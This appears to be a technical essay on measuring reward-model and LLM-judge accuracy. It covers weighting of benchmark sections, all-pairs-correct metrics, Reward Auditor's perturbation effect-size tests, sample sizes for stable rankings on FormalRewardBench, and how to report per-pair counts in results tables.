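Malik and colleagues give the six sections of RewardBench 2 equal weight, although their sizes range from 102 to 495 prompts. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scores 84.1 this way. Weighting every prompt equally would give it about 88.7, because it does best in two of the largest sections. Weighting sections equally also makes the score less certain, because small sections are noisy. The standard error is about 1.1 points, compared with 0.7 for the average over prompts. (Both errors treat the score on the Ties section as a plain accuracy.) For the original RewardBench, Ai2 weights subsets by their number of prompts within most sections, then averages the section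 scores with fixed weights.

An average over all pairs is the better estimate if the test set has the same mix of errors as the answers the scorer will judge in practice. Test sets made from damaged copies rarely have that mix, because the tester chooses how many copies to make with each kind of error. When the mix differs, an average over the kinds of error is easier to interpret, and the separate results for each kind are more useful than either average.

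### Beating every variant

A harder test requires the original to score above all its damaged copies. If the judge gets each pair right with probability 0.716 and the results are independent, it passes on three copies with probability

0.716³ = 36.7%.

Without independence, the share of originals that beat all three copies could be anywhere from 14.8%, if the judge never gets more than one pair wrong per original, to 71.6%, if it always gets all three pairs right or all three wrong. Real results are usually above the independent figure because some originals are harder than others. For example, if the judge gets 93.2% of pairs right for half of the originals and 50% for the rest, its average is still 71.6%, but it scores the original above all three copies 46.7% of the time. The three comparisons also share the original's score, which has a similar effect. Random scores without ties put the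 original first among four answers 25% of the time, not the 12.5% expected if the comparisons were independent.

Differences in detection rates between kinds of damage have the opposite effect. If the judge detects 95% of false dates, 80% of missing facts and 39.8% of scrambled passages, the average is again 71.6%, but the product is only 30%.

*Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese reward models, calls a measure of this type "exact match". MM-RLHF-RewardBench, a benchmark for scorers of images and video, calls its version Acc+ and counts a prompt as correct only if the scorer orders all its response pairs correctly. The benchmark has 170 pairs, according to *DT2IT-MRM* (2026). The Acc+ percentages in *BaseReward* (2025) are consistent with 46 prompts, which would average about 3.7 pairs each. The last column shows the values expected if results on the pairs were independent.

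| Scorer | Pairs correct | All pairs of a prompt correct | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.7% | 13.0% | about 5% |
| GPT-4o | 58.2% | 26.0% | about 14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.4% | 65.2% | about 49% |
| BaseReward | 91.8% | 80.4% | about 73% |

All four scorers do better than they would if their comparisons were independent, partly because a scorer that ranks response A above B and B above C has to rank A above C. With only 46 prompts, the standard error of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 65.2% is about 7 percentage points.

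### Reward Auditor: a test on the size of the lead

A perturbation can shrink a scorer's lead on every pair without changing its accuracy. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests the lead itself. It converts the lead to a confidence between 0 and 1 with the Bradley-Terry formula, then measures how far the confidence falls after a perturbation that should not change which response is better. Five of the ten perturbations change the prompt, for example by adding typos or a random web link. The other five rewrite both responses, for example with synonyms or in another language.

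If D is the drop in confidence on a pair, the effect size is Cohen's d for paired data:

effect size = average of D / standard deviation of D.

To test whether the drop could be due to chance, the method reverses the sign of each D at random and repeats this many times. If the perturbation had no effect, a drop and an equal rise would be equally likely, so the real data should look like the sign-flipped data. If c of the B repetitions give a test statistic at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (c + 1)/(B + 1). A reward model fails if the p-value is small and the effect size exceeds a margin the tester has set. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time, so the method also limits the expected share of false alarms among the failures it reports.

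Zang and colleagues tested 26 reward models, including some general language models used as judges. On chat questions, translating the responses significantly lowered confidence in 22 of the models, and using synonyms did so in 20. Adding emphasis to the prompt, such as quotation marks, did so in only two. Mathematics and code were much less affected than chat and safety. Zang and colleagues write that 21 of the 26 models fail on both prompt and response perturbations, but their results table lists 15 that fail on both and 22 that fail on at least one.

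Some of these drops may be justified, because a user who asked in English may care less about the difference between two answers in another language. An effect size also doesn't measure how large the drop is in absolute terms. An average drop of 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.01 gives an effect size of 1, while a drop of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.40 gives 0.25. As with squared error, multiplying a reward model's scores by ten can change its result.

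The strongest evidence for the method comes from a training experiment. Zang and colleagues used each of ten reward models to train a language model twice, once on clean data and once on perturbed data, and GPT-5 compared the two versions. The reward model's effect size had a rank correlation of −0.88 with the win rate of the version trained on perturbed data. The change in accuracy had a correlation of −0.26, indistinguishable from zero. However, the researchers picked five models with low risk and five with high risk, which tends to inflate the first correlation, and ten models are too few to show how much better the effect size predicts the win rate than the change in accuracy does.

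Recording the result for each pair is useful even without this test. A fall in accuracy from 80% to 78% may mean that 2% of pairs went from right to wrong, or that 12% did while 10% went from wrong to right. Wei and colleagues (2026) make this point for image classifiers in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*.

### How many pairs give a stable ranking?

*FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) tests whether scorers prefer a correct mathematical proof to a flawed one. The proofs are written for Lean, a program that checks them, so most labels are certain. The benchmark has 250 pairs, 50 for each of five kinds of error. Ulusan and colleagues add pairs gradually and report that the ranking of models stabilises at around 250. But the ranking has to match the final one once all 250 pairs are included, so this doesn't show that another 250 pairs would produce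 the same ranking.

At 250 pairs, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 3.2 points, so by Wang's rule two models need to differ by about 6 points. Within one kind of error, the standard error is 7.1 points, which is small enough to separate very good scorers from very bad ones but too large to rank similar ones.

A formula in Li (2026), in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, guarantees that a measured accuracy is within ε of the true value with probability 1 − δ if the number of independent pairs is at least

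ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

With 738 pairs, the measured accuracy is guaranteed to be within 5 percentage points of the true accuracy at 95% confidence. Getting within 2 points takes 4,612 pairs. These counts are cautious, since the usual normal approximation gives only about 385 pairs for 5 points.

Adding pairs of the same kind makes a result more precise, but only for that kind of pair. Li defines accuracy as the probability of correctly ordering a pair drawn from a particular distribution, so it depends on the model, the way its score is read and the chosen pairs. When Li scored RewardBench responses by the probability Qwen2.5 models assigned them, agreement was high on code and lower on safety and on deliberately tricky pairs.

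The choice of pairs can change which judge scores higher. One of the five kinds of flawed "proof" in FormalRewardBench is Python code, which a scorer can reject without following any mathematics. In pairwise judging, the judge model Selene-1-70B averages 44.4% over all five kinds and GPT-5.2 averages 37.2%. Without the Python pairs, Selene falls to 31.5% and GPT-5.2 only to 37.0%.

### What to put in the results table

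The published FormalRewardBench results also show why a report needs counts. Each kind of error has 50 pairs, so the percentages for the five kinds give the number of correct pairs. For several models, that number doesn't match the overall accuracy unless some pairs are missing from the total. These are results from pointwise judging:

| Model | Correct pairs | Share of all 250 | Published overall | Total that would fit |
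|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 164 | 65.6% | 70.1% | 234 |
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B | 131 | 52.4% | 52.8% | 248 |
| GPT-5.1 | 79 | 31.6% | 41.8% | 189 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28 | 11.2% | 50.9% | 55 |

The most likely explanation is that the overall figures leave out pairs without a usable score, while the breakdown counts them as wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranks fourth in the published list, but it would be near the bottom if the overall figures included all 250 pairs.

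A report can avoid this by giving wins, ties, losses and invalid outputs for each kind of edit. The example table below uses invented results for 250 originals, each with four damaged copies and one paraphrase.

| Edit | Original higher (W) | Equal (T) | Original lower (L) | Invalid | Strict | Half-credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False date or number | 205 | 38 | 5 | 2 | 82.0% | 89.6% |
| Missing fact | 168 | 72 | 8 | 2 | 67.2% | 81.6% |
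| Broken calculation | 214 | 25 | 8 | 3 | 85.6% | 90.6% |
| Scrambled order | 121 | 111 | 17 | 1 | 48.4% | 70.6% |
| All damage | 708 | 246 | 38 | 8 | 70.8% | 83.1% |
| Faithful paraphrase | 31 | 196 | 22 | 1 | – | – |

For the paraphrase, the right result is a tie, which the judge gave in 78.4% of cases. The settings belong beside the counts:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Main rule | half credit for ties, none for invalid outputs |
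| 95% interval | 80.8–85.4%, resampling the 250 originals |
| Original beat all four copies | 84 of 250 (33.6%) |
| Score scale | whole numbers from 1 to 10 |
| How the score was read | the number the judge wrote, not a mean over token probabilities |
| Decoding | temperature 1, reasoning before the score |
| Runs | one per answer |

Readers can use these counts to work out the accuracy under any of the counting rules. To compare the judge with another on the same pairs, or to check the interval, they also need a file with one row per pair, with the original's identifier, the kind of edit and both scores. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) can compute paired and clustered errors from a table of individual results.
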